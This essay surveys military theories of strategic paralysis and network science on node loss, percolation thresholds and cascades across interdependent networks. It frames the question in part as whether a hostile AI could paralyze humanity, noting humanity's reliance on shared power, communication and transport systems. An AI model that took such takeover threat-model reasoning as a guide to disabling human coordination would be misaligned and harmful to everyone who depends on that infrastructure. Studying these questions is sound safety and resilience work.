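# Centralized and decentralized targets: when attacks meant to paralyze an adversary fail

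## The argument that paralysis works only on centralized targets

In military theory, *paralysis* means making an adversary, whether a state, an army, a guerrilla movement or a criminal gang, unable to decide, coordinate or act without destroying most of its people or forces. The most familiar method is *decapitation*, which means killing or capturing leaders to disable their organization. An attacker can also cut the leaders' communications, or take away the fuel and money their subordinates need. A common objection is that such attacks work only on adversaries with a center, and that an adversary made up of many loosely linked parts will absorb its losses and reorganize. Soldiers and analysts have argued over this since the 1990s, mostly about guerrillas, terrorists and drug traffickers. The same argument bears on whether a hostile artificial intelligence could paralyze humanity, which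 has many governments and no common leader.

### The enemy as a system

The modern case for paralysis owes much to John Warden, a US Air Force colonel whose ideas, according to War on the Rocks, underpinned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War. Warden drew every enemy as five concentric rings, with leadership at the center and, moving outward, essentials such as energy and money, infrastructure, the population, and the armed forces. Newton's *Strategic Paralysis in Irregular Warfare* summarizes Warden's 1995 article "The Enemy as a System" through its comparison with the human body, in which a body cut off from its brain may go on functioning but no longer acts as a human being.

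In *Air Theory for the Twenty-First Century*, Warden uses a drug cartel to show how paralysis would spread. If suppliers and street dealers hear nothing from headquarters for some time, their money and stocks run low, nobody protects them from competitors, and they start looking for another cartel or other work. The cartel stops selling drugs, although almost nobody in it has been harmed. If the attacker cannot find the leader, Warden moves one ring outward and targets the cartel's finances. The US Air Force, in its reading-list entry for *Airpower Reborn*, a book on Warden and his fellow theorist John Boyd, cautions against treating the rings as a ranking of targets. But Warden does say that leadership is always the most lucrative place to induce paralysis, so critics who focus on the center are addressing a position he held.

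### The objection in its main forms

In 2008 James Mattis, the Marine general who led US Joint Forces Command, ordered his staff to stop using "effects-based operations", methods in which planners choose targets for how a strike will affect the enemy's behavior rather than for the damage itself. In the memo, *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, Mattis conceded that these methods help against what he called closed systems, such as power grids, road networks and railways, where planners can measure what a strike does. He objected to applying them to war as a whole, which he called a "complex adaptive system", a phrase from the analysts Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen. The parts of an *adaptive system* change their behavior in response to what happens to them. Scherrer (2003), in *Risks and Vulnerabilities of Network-Centric Forces*, a student paper at the US Naval War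 College, gives termite colonies and the immune system as examples. Neither has a central controller, and no single part is aware of what the whole is doing.

Mattis's complaint in the memo was that planners cannot correctly anticipate how complex systems will react. His examples of such systems are leadership, societies and political systems, so a dictator and his inner circle belong in the same category as an insurgent network. He was not contrasting centralized enemies with distributed ones. An unpredictable system can also fall apart as well as hold together. Scherrer notes that complex adaptive systems are both resilient and potentially sensitive, so a small disturbance sometimes produces a very large change.

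The evidence in Mattis's memo also poses a problem for the objection. By his account, some Israeli officers had come to believe before the 2006 war with Hezbollah that precise air attacks on critical military systems could completely immobilize an enemy, with little or no need for ground forces. Assessments after the war named overreliance on these ideas as one of the main causes of Israel's poor performance. That case fits the objection, but Mattis also lists Iraq in 1991, Kosovo in 1999 and the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq as cases where precision strikes alone proved ineffective against states with strong central governments. If he is right, attacks meant to paralyze an adversary can fail even when the adversary is centralized.

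Warden interprets the 1991 Gulf War differently. He writes that within minutes the coalition attacked over a hundred key targets, phone service fell sharply, the lights went out and air defense centers stopped controlling their units. But he also reports that Saddam Hussein failed for several weeks to grasp what the bombing was doing to him, partly because it had disrupted the communications that would have carried the damage reports. Paralysis requires cutting a leader off from information and from his forces, but to surrender, he needs to know how badly the war is going and still be able to give orders.

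John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who wrote for the RAND Corporation, treated the number of centers as the main issue. They coined the word "netwar" for conflicts fought by dispersed groups, and in *The Advent Of Netwar* (1996) they contrasted sprawling "leaderless" networks with tight-knit hierarchies. A fuller version, *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)*, opens the 2001 collection *Networks and Netwars*. A *node* is one member or part of a network, and a *hub* is a node with far more links than most. In a chain network, as in smuggling, goods and messages pass from each node to the next. In a hub network, everyone must go through one central node. In an all-channel network, every node has a link to every other. An organization is *centralized* if its links run through one center, *decentralized* if they run through several, and *distributed* if they run through many roughly equal points.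 The all-channel network is the purest distributed case. Arquilla and Ronfeldt write that, ideally, it has "no precise heart or head that can be targeted".

Arquilla and Ronfeldt describe the all-channel network as the hardest type of network to organize and sustain, because it may require dense communications. It may also depend on a doctrine that members share deeply enough to act without orders. Many real groups are mixtures. An all-channel council at the top may run its operations through hubs and chains, or a loose network may contain small ranked teams. Such mixtures give an attacker something to target. Scherrer notes that networks in which a few hubs hold most of the links withstand random losses well but may fail if an attacker targets the hubs.

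Ronfeldt and Arquilla (2001), in *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future*, went further and judged that networks had so far held the advantage over hierarchical states. They wrote just after the September 11 attacks and drew on conflicts then in the news, including al-Qaeda's campaign and the 1999 Seattle protests. Choosing cases this way probably makes networks look more successful than they were, since the ones that police broke up early never made the news.

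The most popular version of this argument comes from a business book, *The Starfish and the Spider* (2006), by Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom. It compares centralized organizations, such as the Aztec Empire, to spiders, which have a central brain. It compares decentralized ones, such as the Apache, to starfish, which have no such center and can regrow after losing an arm, sometimes into two animals. The starfish combines two advantages, having no head to lose and growing back, but an organization can easily have one without the other. Brafman and Beckstrom do not think starfish organizations are invincible, and one way they recommend fighting them is to make them centralize.

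One of their examples raises a further difficulty, because whether the attack succeeded depends on whether the target was a particular service or file sharing as a whole. The record companies won their lawsuits against file-sharing services such as Grokster, but other services, including Kazaa and eMule, took up the business. Bousquet (2008), in *Chaoplexic warfare or the future of military organization*, describes a similar outcome in Colombia, where the authorities dismantled the Cali and Medellín cartels in the 1990s and the drug trade moved to several hundred smaller groups, which were far less vulnerable to decapitation. Even in Warden's imagined success, the dealers look for other cartels. Both drug cases can be considered victories for paralysis if the target is the cartel, but defeats if it is the trade.

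### Warden's reply

Warden had an answer to the claim that some enemies lack the necessary structure. In his view "every organization follows the same organizational scheme", and only the details vary. He supports this by setting very different organizations side by side:

| Ring | State | Drug cartel | Electric company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Government, communication, security | Leader, communication, security | Central control |
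| Essentials | Energy, food, money | Coca source and its conversion | Heat or water power in, electricity out |
| Infrastructure | Roads, airfields, factories | Roads, airways, sea lanes | Transmission lines |
| Population | People | Growers, distributors, processors | Workers |
| Fighting mechanism | Military, police, firefighters | Street soldiers | Repair crews |

Newton extends the scheme to insurgencies, which he thinks depend on the decisions of a few key individuals. If an attacker cannot reach them, he would isolate and discredit them through the outer rings, which he accepts is harder and slower. His cases include Sinn Fein in Northern Ireland, the Sandinistas in Nicaragua and John Garang's movement in Sudan, all of which moved from fighting into politics. These cases suggest that leaders matter for ending a war, but they offer little support for decapitation. Garang negotiated the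 2005 settlement with the Sudanese government, which he could not have done if he had been killed.

The table also gives Warden's argument too little support. His examples include a cartel and an electric company, which both have a head, but no all-channel network. Even if every organization needs leadership, the same few people don't necessarily have to provide it, and it may continue after an attacker removes them.

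The better part of the reply concerns speed. Warden recommends "parallel attack", striking so many parts of a system at nearly the same time that it can neither defend nor repair itself. He compares it to death by a thousand cuts. This does not require the enemy to have a center, since an attacker who can reach nearly everything doesn't need to find the vital part. The extreme case is a *total attacker*, an idealized attacker that can strike every node at once and keep striking. No air force comes close to this, but the idea shows that the protection in a distributed structure depends partly on the attacker's limits: too few weapons, too little information, or pauses in which the defender can recover.

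### What "centralized" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several properties. A *hierarchy* is an organization with ranks and orders from above. An organization is *leader-dependent* if it works badly, or not at all, without particular people at the top. The two often go together but need not. A government ministry with a trained deputy behind every post is a hierarchy, but it is not leader-dependent because a deputy can take over if the minister dies. Jenna Jordan's statistical work on militant groups suggests that this kind of bureaucracy helps them outlast their leaders. A small sect with no ranks may dissolve when its founder dies. Arquilla and Ronfeldt make related distinctions. They describe the middle of a hub network as central but not hierarchical, and note that a hierarchy can consist of separate cells, as some subversive organizations do.

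An organization can decentralize decisions and still be a hierarchy. Bousquet describes how the German army of the First World War developed *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-oriented tactics. The army kept its ranks but moved some decisions down to the units doing the fighting. Mattis, the most prominent military critic of effects-based planning, wanted something similar for American forces, one of the world's largest hierarchies. Commanders would state their intent clearly and subordinates would decide how to carry it out. He thought decentralized command helps forces prevail when information is poor.

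A target can be distributed without being able to adapt, like a thousand identical pumps running on timers. The wires of a power grid have few ways of adapting, which is presumably why Mattis counted the grid as a closed system. But Warden's table lists repair crews as part of the electric company, and repair crews learn, so whether a grid is closed or adaptive depends on whether one includes the people who run it.

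A centralized organization can also look decentralized when its center is hidden. Arquilla and Ronfeldt recount that the Somali warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid kept full command of his forces through runners and drum codes while evading capture.

### Five claims to test

With these properties separated, the objection comes apart into five claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the next.

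1. *Removing leaders disables centralized targets.* Proponents of the objection tend to grant this without much argument. It is most plausible for leader-dependent organizations and least plausible for hierarchies with successors ready. If it is false in general, the contrast between centralized and distributed targets loses half its force.

2. *Distributed targets keep working after losing nodes.* This depends on *redundancy*, meaning spare parts or paths that already exist and can take over when others are lost. It also depends on the absence of hidden hubs, and on whether losses stay where they fall. In a *cascade*, each failure causes further ones, and the links that let a network route around damage may then carry the damage along.

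3. *They replace what they lose.* *Regenerative capacity* is the ability to make new parts, leaders or links after losses. Redundancy runs out once the attacker has used up the spares, whereas regeneration can continue for as long as enough survivors have the time and materials. The outcome therefore turns on rates, and parallel attack is an attempt to win on rate.

4. *Survivors can still resist effectively.* *Survivability*, the chance that an organization or population continues to exist under attack, differs from *strategic capacity*, the ability to choose a common goal, concentrate effort on it, change course and make binding agreements. Scherrer gives an example from the Somme in 1918, where independently operating German units retook in four days ground that the British had fought over for four months. Headquarters communications then broke down, exhausted soldiers began looting British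 stores, and the Germans failed to exploit the breakthrough. The units were still there and still armed.

5. *Humanity is such a target.* No one person's death would leave the species without leaders, and people can train new ones. On the other hand, large populations rely on shared power, communication and transport systems, so humanity may be distributed in its politics and a good deal less so in its supplies. The standard of success matters as well. *Eradication* means the permanent reduction of a pathogen or species to zero, worldwide or in a defined area, and an attacker aiming at that would have to find the last survivors. An attacker who wanted only to stop people from organizing a response could leave most of them alive.

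## Mathematical models of networks that lose nodes

The claim that distributed targets keep working after losing nodes is the easiest of the five to model mathematically. A modeler draws a network, deletes nodes, and counts how many of the remaining nodes can still reach one another. The US Air Force sponsored an early study of this kind, about communications meant to survive a nuclear attack.

### A grid built to survive attack

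In *On Distributed Communications*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Baran (1964) set out to design a network that would let several hundred stations keep communicating after an enemy attack. He compared centralized, decentralized and distributed networks. He concentrated on the distributed type because losing a few nodes may be enough to destroy even a decentralized network. He drew the distributed network as a grid in which each station links to several neighbors.

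Paul Baran counted a station as surviving only if it escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of surviving stations, so small groups cut off from the rest counted as lost. He measured spare links by a "redundancy level". A network at level one has the fewest links that can join all its stations, and a network at level two has twice as many.

Baran then simulated attacks on a square grid of 18 by 18 stations, 324 in all, giving every station the same probability of destruction and raising it from zero to one. At a probability of 50%, about half the stations are destroyed however good the wiring is. Baran wanted to know how many more the network would lose because they were cut off. At a redundancy level of about three, it lost almost no additional stations this way, even under very heavy attack, and going beyond three or four gained little. But the survival curves had sharp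 break-points, meaning that the grid withstood increasingly heavy attacks up to a certain level and then deteriorated rapidly.

He also considered an attacker who tries to cut the grid in two. If the cut crosses 32 links and each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target, the attacker needs 288 weapons to be over 90% sure of success. Even if the attack succeeded, the largest remaining group would contain almost half the stations. He judged such an attack so risky for the attacker that he treated one spread evenly over all stations as the worst case. This assumption is reasonable for a grid because no station matters much more than its neighbors.

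Spare links alone were not enough. Baran simulated another network in which each pair of stations had three separate routes, all fixed in advance, and communication suffered markedly even when nodes or links were only slightly unreliable. The grid did better because its switches could use any surviving route. Each station kept a table of how many times other stations had relayed the messages it received over each link. It sent new messages along the link with the lowest number, or the next best if that link was busy or destroyed. In a simulation of 49 stations that began with empty tables, the network was routing traffic efficiently within half a second, although no station had a map of the whole network.

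### Networks with hubs and without

The stations in the grid are nearly equal because an engineer designed them that way. Many networks grow without such a plan, and their nodes can be very unequal. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) tested what difference this makes by simulating two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. In the *random network*, the links joined randomly chosen pairs of nodes, so most nodes had close to four links. The *scale-free network* grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. In such a network, the number of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k, slowly enough that a few nodes, the hubs, have very many links.

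They then removed nodes either at random, as accidents would, or in order from the best-connected down, as an informed attacker would. When 5% of the nodes in the scale-free network failed at random, the average shortest path between the remaining nodes, counted in links, did not change. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. As random losses mounted, the network shrank slowly, with single nodes dropping off. Under attack, it broke into small fragments once about 18% of the nodes were gone.

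Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 domains (groups of computers and routers under one administration), randomly removing 2.5% of the domains did not change the average distance between them, whereas removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map broke into disconnected pieces when an attack removed about 3% of the best-connected domains, and a sample of 325,729 web pages did so at 6.7%.

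Average distance is an awkward measure once a network starts to break up, because the distance between nodes in separate fragments is undefined. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues (2002) showed in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* that measuring only the largest fragment can be misleading. In a scale-free network under attack, the average distance within that fragment climbed to 30 after the loss of 10% of the nodes, then dropped to 4 after the loss of 20%, as if the network had recovered. They preferred "efficiency", which is the average of one divided by the distance between each pair of nodes, with unreachable pairs counted as zero. The network was fragile by this measure too, since removing the top 2% of nodes halved its efficiency. Efficiency fell by only about a third in a second type of scale-free network, where a node's neighbors also tend to link to each other.

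### The percolation threshold

Percolation theory, a branch of physics and mathematics, explains the sharp break-points. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* introduces it with pebbles dropped at random on the crossings of a square lattice. Neighboring pebbles form clusters, which stay small until the pebbles reach a critical density and the clusters merge into one that spans the lattice. Removing nodes from a network is the same process in reverse. The *giant component* is a connected cluster that contains a substantial share of all the nodes, however large the network. The *percolation threshold* is the fraction of nodes whose removal makes the giant component disappear.

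Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived this threshold for random losses. Their formula uses a quantity κ (kappa), which is the mean of the squared number of links divided by the mean number of links. The reasoning is fairly simple. Suppose someone follows a link to the node at its other end. More links lead to well-connected nodes, so this node has κ links on average, which is more than a typical node has. One of them is the link just followed, which leaves κ − 1 ways onward. If a fraction f of all nodes has disappeared at random, about (κ − 1)(1 − f) of those ways still lead to a survivor. While that number is above one, each step opens up more than one further step, and the cluster can extend through the whole network. Below one, the cluster soon comes to an end. Setting the number equal to one gives the threshold:

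f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

For a random network that averages four links per node, the mean of the squared number of links is 4² + 4 = 20. Dividing by 4 gives κ = 5, so f = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The network loses its giant component only after 75% of its nodes are lost at random, but many surviving nodes are cut off well before that. The theory of random networks implies that the giant component still contains about four-fifths of the surviving nodes after a loss of 50%, but fewer than a third after a loss of 70%.

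The 75% conflicts with a figure in the original experiment. Albert and colleagues reported that their random network, which also averaged four links per node, broke apart after losing about 28% of its nodes, with little difference between random and targeted losses. For random losses, that figure contradicts the formula. In a later review, *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, Albert and Barabási adopt the formula and add that random networks, too, break down sooner when the best-connected nodes are removed first. *Network resilience* (2020), another review, also gives the rule that yields 75%, which is one minus the reciprocal of the average number of links. The 28% is therefore plausible only for targeted attacks.

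### Why removing hubs changes the result

Because κ depends on the square of the number of links, a few large hubs can raise it greatly. In a scale-free network of a million nodes, the number of nodes with k links might fall off as k to the power of −2.5, roughly the pattern researchers reported for the Internet. For such a network, the approximations in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* give a largest hub with about 10,000 links and a κ of about 100. The threshold is then 1 − 1/99, so about 99% of the nodes must fail at random before the giant component disappears. Random failures mostly hit the many small nodes, which do little to hold the network together.

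*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) showed that removing hubs first damages a network in two ways, by lowering κ and by cutting many of the surviving nodes' links. If an attacker removes the best-connected 1% of the same network, the paper's equations give the largest remaining hub only about 22 links, which by itself lowers κ from 100 to about 5. The surviving nodes also lose the links that led to removed hubs, about 22% of their total. Removing 1% of the nodes at random would cut only 1% of their links. The network still holds together at this point, but the equations imply that it breaks apart once the attacker has removed between 5% and 6% of the nodes. The random network averaging four links per node breaks apart at about 36% by the same method, so targeting helps the attacker even where there are no large hubs, though far less.

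Real networks vary widely, as the thresholds in *Network Science* show:

| Network | Nodes lost at random before it falls apart | Best-connected nodes removed before it falls apart |
|---|---|---|
| Citations between papers | 96% | 76% |
| Film actors who worked together | 98% | 55% |
| Power grid | 61% | 20% |
| Mobile phone calls | 78% | 20% |
| Internet | 92% | 16% |
| Email | 92% | 4% |

The citation and actor networks have many links per node, so most nodes still have other connections when a hub disappears. The Internet's 16% is several times the 3% in the study from 2000. The textbook used a map of individual routers, while the study used a map of domains. An estimate of a network's fragility can depend heavily on what the analyst counts as a node.

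### Having no one in charge and having no hubs

"Decentralized" can also mean either that no one is in charge or that there are no hubs, and these results show that a network can have one property without the other. Nobody decides who may email whom, yet the email network in the table falls apart after losing 4% of its nodes. Baran's grid has no hubs, but only because a central planner would have laid it out that way. When newcomers choose their own links and prefer those who are already popular, hubs form without anyone intending it. Albert and colleagues pointed out that this goes against the common belief that attacks on networks without central management are less successful. A leaderless movement is therefore not necessarily robust against paralysis, since its members may all depend on the same few couriers, bankers or websites.

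*Network Science* notes that removing hubs in order assumes detailed knowledge of the network. An attacker without that knowledge has to strike more or less at random, and networks with large hubs withstand random losses best. Keeping the hubs' identities secret therefore helps such a network a great deal. Secrecy helps a grid of nearly equal nodes less, because even a complete map would not reveal an especially valuable target.

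A network can also have a hub without depending on it. In the textbook's example of a small network with one center and six outer nodes, linking the outer nodes to each other doubles the number of links and keeps the network in one piece if the center is lost. The textbook also reports that, for larger networks with a given number of links, the design that best withstands random failures and attacks combined has one very large hub, with all the other nodes equally well connected. If those other nodes have enough links among themselves, destroying the hub causes one large loss but leaves no further weak point, so the attack does not paralyze the network.

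### Limits of the models

Researchers disagree about how common scale-free networks are. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 data sets from biology, technology, society and information systems. Only 4% showed the strongest evidence of scale-free structure, and 52% showed the weakest. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that real data never follow a pure power law. Using a definition that requires the pattern only among the best-connected nodes, they concluded that scale-free networks are not so rare. *A Bayesian model for sparse graphs with flexible degree distribution* (2018) raises the related objection that any finite network has a largest possible hub, so a strict test will tend to reject a pure power law even when the process that generated the network is scale-free.

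The dispute affects the extreme figures more than the general lesson. A network needs enormous hubs to survive the random loss of 99% of its nodes, but an attacker gains whenever some nodes have many more links than others, whether or not the distribution follows a power law. The power grid in the table is not scale-free, but an attacker can still break it apart by removing a third as many nodes as random loss would require.

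A more serious limitation is that, apart from the routing in Baran's grid, these models include no response to damage. The surviving nodes do not form new links or replace lost nodes. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* notes that such models are of little use for predicting the Internet's resilience over time, because people repair faults as they occur. It also calculates that, even when all the failures are simultaneous, the Internet is less resilient than the estimate of over 99% had suggested. For a human organization, a model without repairs is most accurate when the whole attack takes place within hours. The longer the attack lasts, the more the model overstates the damage.

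The models also measure whether nodes can reach each other, but an organization needs more than that. Cohen and colleagues found that paths become very long as a network nears its threshold. In a cluster of 10,000 nodes, a message might have to pass through about a hundred intermediaries, when it would normally need fewer than ten. The remaining links may also be overloaded. Albert and Barabási give the example of a major Internet router whose loss diverts traffic to others that lack the capacity for it. The result is a cascade, which can spread to other networks.

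In other cases the models overestimate the damage, because a group can keep working after it loses contact with the rest of the network. Baran counted isolated groups as lost, which makes sense for a military command that has to act as a whole, but a guerrilla band or a farming village may manage for years without outside contact. The size of the giant component is therefore a better guide to whether a network can still act as a whole than to whether its parts will survive.

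## Models and laboratory tests of failures that spread between networks

Nodes can also fail because something outside their network fails. A power station may need a computer to control it, and the computer needs electricity, so losses in either network can cause losses in the other. This is a serious problem for the claim that distributed targets keep working after losing nodes, because even a target without a center or hubs can be vulnerable in this way.

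### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built the standard model of the problem, which researchers often illustrate with the 2003 blackout in Italy. It has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Every node in A depends on one randomly chosen node in B, which depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to the giant component of its own network. Failures then spread in rounds:

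1. An accident or attack removes a random share of the nodes in A, and their partners in B fail.
2. The losses break up network A. Nodes outside its giant component fail, and so do their partners in B.
3. The losses break up network B. Nodes outside its giant component fail, and so do their partners in A.
4. The damage passes back and forth until a round causes no new failures or no giant component remains.

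The damage keeps spreading because the two networks have different links. A node in the middle of A may have a partner that is connected to the rest of B by a single link.

For two random networks that both average k links per node, the outcome follows from one equation:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

Here p is the share of nodes left after the initial loss, and P is the share still working at the end. A node needs at least one link to another working node. The probability that it has none is exp(−kP), so the term in parentheses is the probability that it has at least one. That term is squared because the node's partner needs such a link too.

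P = 0 always solves the equation. Substituting x = kP gives kp = x/(1 − exp(−x))² for any other solution. The right-hand side is very large when x is close to zero and grows again when x is large, with a minimum of 2.4554 at x = 1.2564. If kp is below 2.4554, P = 0 is the only solution. The threshold is therefore p = 2.4554/k, where a share of 1.2564/k is still working. In a single network the term in parentheses is not squared, and x/(1 − exp(−x)) falls smoothly to 1 as x approaches zero, so the working share shrinks to zero as the network approaches its threshold of p = 1/k.

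With four links per node, the coupled threshold is 2.4554/4, or about 0.61, so the pair collapses after losing about 39% of its nodes. One such network alone would collapse only after losing 75%. Just before the pair collapses, about 31% of the original nodes are still working, and a slightly larger initial loss reduces that to zero.

The equations of Buldyrev and colleagues also give the course of the cascade. If the initial loss is 40%, just over the threshold, the working share falls as follows:

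| Round | Share of nodes still working |
|---|---|
| Initial loss | 60% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 15 | 0% |

A single network would have stopped at 53%. The pair loses less and less per round until about the eighth, when it might seem to be stabilizing, and then the losses accelerate. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, point out that defenders could stop a cascade with few resources during the slow phase. They would have to recognize this phase in time, though. Chance also matters close to the threshold. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, some runs with the same settings kept a giant component and others fragmented completely.

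Interdependent networks collapse more easily when there are more of them. Gao, Buldyrev and Havlin (2011) showed in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* that for n networks the exponent 2 in the equation becomes n. With four links per node, three networks collapse after a loss of about 23%, and five after about 4%.

### Why hubs stop helping

Large hubs protect a single network from random losses, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupled networks become more fragile when the number of links varies more widely between nodes. A hub's partner is a random node in the other network, where most nodes have few links. If that partner drops out of its giant component, the hub fails too, however many links it has. When the average number of links is fixed, large hubs also leave fewer links for other nodes, so more nodes are poorly connected and prone to dropping out.

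In one of their examples, a pair of scale-free networks averaging about 3.6 links per node collapses after a random loss of about 25%. By the formula above, two random networks with the same average would collapse after a loss of about 31%. Gao and colleagues found that networks in which every node has the same number of links withstand damage much better than random ones.

Hiding which nodes are hubs is therefore less useful than in a single network, since random strikes can be enough to bring down a coupled pair. This result depends on nodes being paired at random across the two networks. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which networks were more robust when nodes depended on partners with a similar number of links, or when the best-connected nodes had backups.

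### Weaker coupling, backups and distance

In reality, many nodes can do without a partner. A server with an emergency generator keeps running when the local power station fails. *Interdependent networks* (2010) extended the model to pairs in which only some nodes depend on the other network, and showed that weakening the coupling enough turns the sudden collapse into a gradual decline. A later review, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), includes simulations of two partly coupled pairs with 2.5 links per node. They fall between the extremes that the two threshold formulas give:

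| Nodes that need a partner | Initial loss in A that causes breakdown | Type of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Gradual |
| 20% in A, 75% in B | About 40% | Gradual |
| 70% in A, 60% in B | About 25% | Sudden |
| All | About 2% | Sudden |

Having several suppliers is another form of redundancy. In the model of *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (2010), a communication station keeps working as long as at least one of its power stations does.

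Weak coupling can offer much less protection when geography limits which nodes are linked. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models two networks as square lattices, in which nodes link only to their neighbors, as in Baran's grid. Random networks decline gradually if the coupling between them is below a certain level, but any coupling at all makes these lattices collapse abruptly. A lattice on its own breaks down after losing about 41% of its nodes, while two fully coupled lattices break down once each has lost about 17%.

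The distance between partners also affects how failures spread. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work on lattices whose nodes depend on partners within a fixed range. If the range is very short, most further failures fall inside areas that have already failed, and the lattice declines gradually. If it is very long, failures scatter over the whole lattice until it collapses everywhere at once. The lattice is most fragile at an intermediate range, about the size of the holes left by the initial loss, because failures at the edge of a hole then cause failures just beyond it, and the hole grows until the whole lattice has failed.

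Repair can also stop a cascade. Di Muro and colleagues simulated crews who, after each round of failures, had a certain probability of fixing each failed node that bordered the giant component in both networks. For a given initial loss, the networks recovered completely if this probability was above a critical value and collapsed if it was below. When every node had five links, repairs could save the pair of networks from a 60% loss that would otherwise have destroyed it. The attacker in this model strikes only once, so the crews never have to repair the same node after a second attack.

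### Tests with superconductors

For more than a decade, researchers had only calculations and simulations of such cascades. Then Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues built a physical version, described in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (2022). They stacked two small lattices of indium oxide, a material that loses its electrical resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero. A thin film of aluminum oxide between the lattices blocked electric current but let heat through.

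In this device, a segment fails when it stops being superconducting. It then resists the current and gives off heat, which warms the segment opposite and may make it fail too. If it does, the current in its layer shifts to other segments, and any that are overloaded also fail and send heat back. Current therefore connects the segments within each layer, and heat makes the layers depend on each other.

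When the researchers ran current through one layer at a time, it lost its superconductivity gradually as the temperature rose. When they ran the same current through both layers at once, both lost it abruptly and together if the current was strong enough. Their calculations reproduced this and also showed an intermediate range of currents in which one layer lost its superconductivity gradually at first and then abruptly. To become superconducting again, the pair had to cool well below the temperature at which it had failed, because the failed segments kept heating each other.

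The slow phase of the cascade also appears in the laboratory. In *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024) set the current very close to the critical value. The resistance barely changed for up to thousands of seconds, then suddenly dropped to zero. Heat passes between the layers in about a millionth of a second or less, so the delay came from a very long chain of small changes. On average, each segment that switched caused about one other to switch, which is just enough to keep the chain going. The networks were regaining superconductivity during these measurements, so the cascade was one of recoveries. The researchers expect failures to follow the same pattern, and simulations by Bonamassa and colleagues support this. Small samples changed gradually because they gave off too little heat to couple the layers.

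Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025), in *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, produced the same abrupt change in a single layer, without a second network, by using a stronger current that made the layer's segments heat one another. To check that heat was responsible, they compared a layer on glass with one on silicon, which carries heat away better. At 100 microamperes the layer on glass changed abruptly while the one on silicon still changed gradually, and at 170 both changed abruptly. They suggest that traffic jams and overloaded information networks may work in a similar way. If so, an analyst who looks only for dependence between networks could miss dependence within one.

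The most recent work suggests that dependence may not always do harm. In simulations calibrated to the experiments, Yadid and colleagues reproduced the gradual, spreading and system-wide types of collapse known from the lattice models. They also found that two layers exchanging heat over long distances stayed superconducting at slightly higher temperatures than layers exchanging it only locally, because the same amount of heat was spread over a larger area and affected each segment less. This cannot happen in the abstract models, where a dependency link is equally strong at any distance. Yadid and colleagues present the result only as proof that such stabilization is possible.

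The experiments confirm that the cascade is a real physical process, but they do not show that the model describes infrastructure well. The layers have no operators, batteries or repair crews, and the researchers chose the materials so that the layers would depend on each other.

### The objections of power engineers

Power engineers already doubted models that reduce a grid to nodes and links. In such models a failed node typically harms its neighbors, but when a line or substation fails in a real grid, its power shifts to all the parallel routes at once. The next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away, and a nearby one may carry less power than before.

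Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared two measures based only on the map of a grid with the size of the blackout in a model that calculated power flows and overloads. The map measures were the average path length and "connectivity loss", the share of generators that the average node could no longer reach. The researchers used 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 29,261 nodes in all, and a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes at a time from each, either at random or by various rules.

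Targeted removal did more damage than random loss on average by each measure, but the measures matched much less closely in individual cases. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was only 0.48, and many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of the generators still caused very large blackouts. The measures also gave different results for which nodes mattered most. An earlier map-based study had concluded that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could be especially damaging, but in the power-flow model such removals blacked out about 5% of demand on average, compared with 20% for random ones. Relying on a map can therefore make a grid look safer than it is and lead to protecting the wrong places.

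Even when a model includes overloads, its results depend on how modelers remove the overloaded lines. Valdez and colleagues report that when modelers remove one overloaded line at a time and recalculate the flows after each, they get blackouts of all sizes, with small ones the most common. When they remove all the overloaded lines at once, blackouts tend to be either small or enormous. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, by contrast, the order of failures does not affect the final result.

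In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman, Hines and colleagues applied the same criticism to models of coupled networks. They argue that the original model leaves out the reason for connecting a grid to a communication network, which is to let operators see an overload and reduce demand or generation before it spreads. The model also makes failures pass between the networks too easily. Most nodes in a grid's control network have batteries, and a power station that loses contact with the control center usually keeps running. By their account, communication failures in the 2003 Italian blackout delayed restoring power but did not enlarge the area affected.

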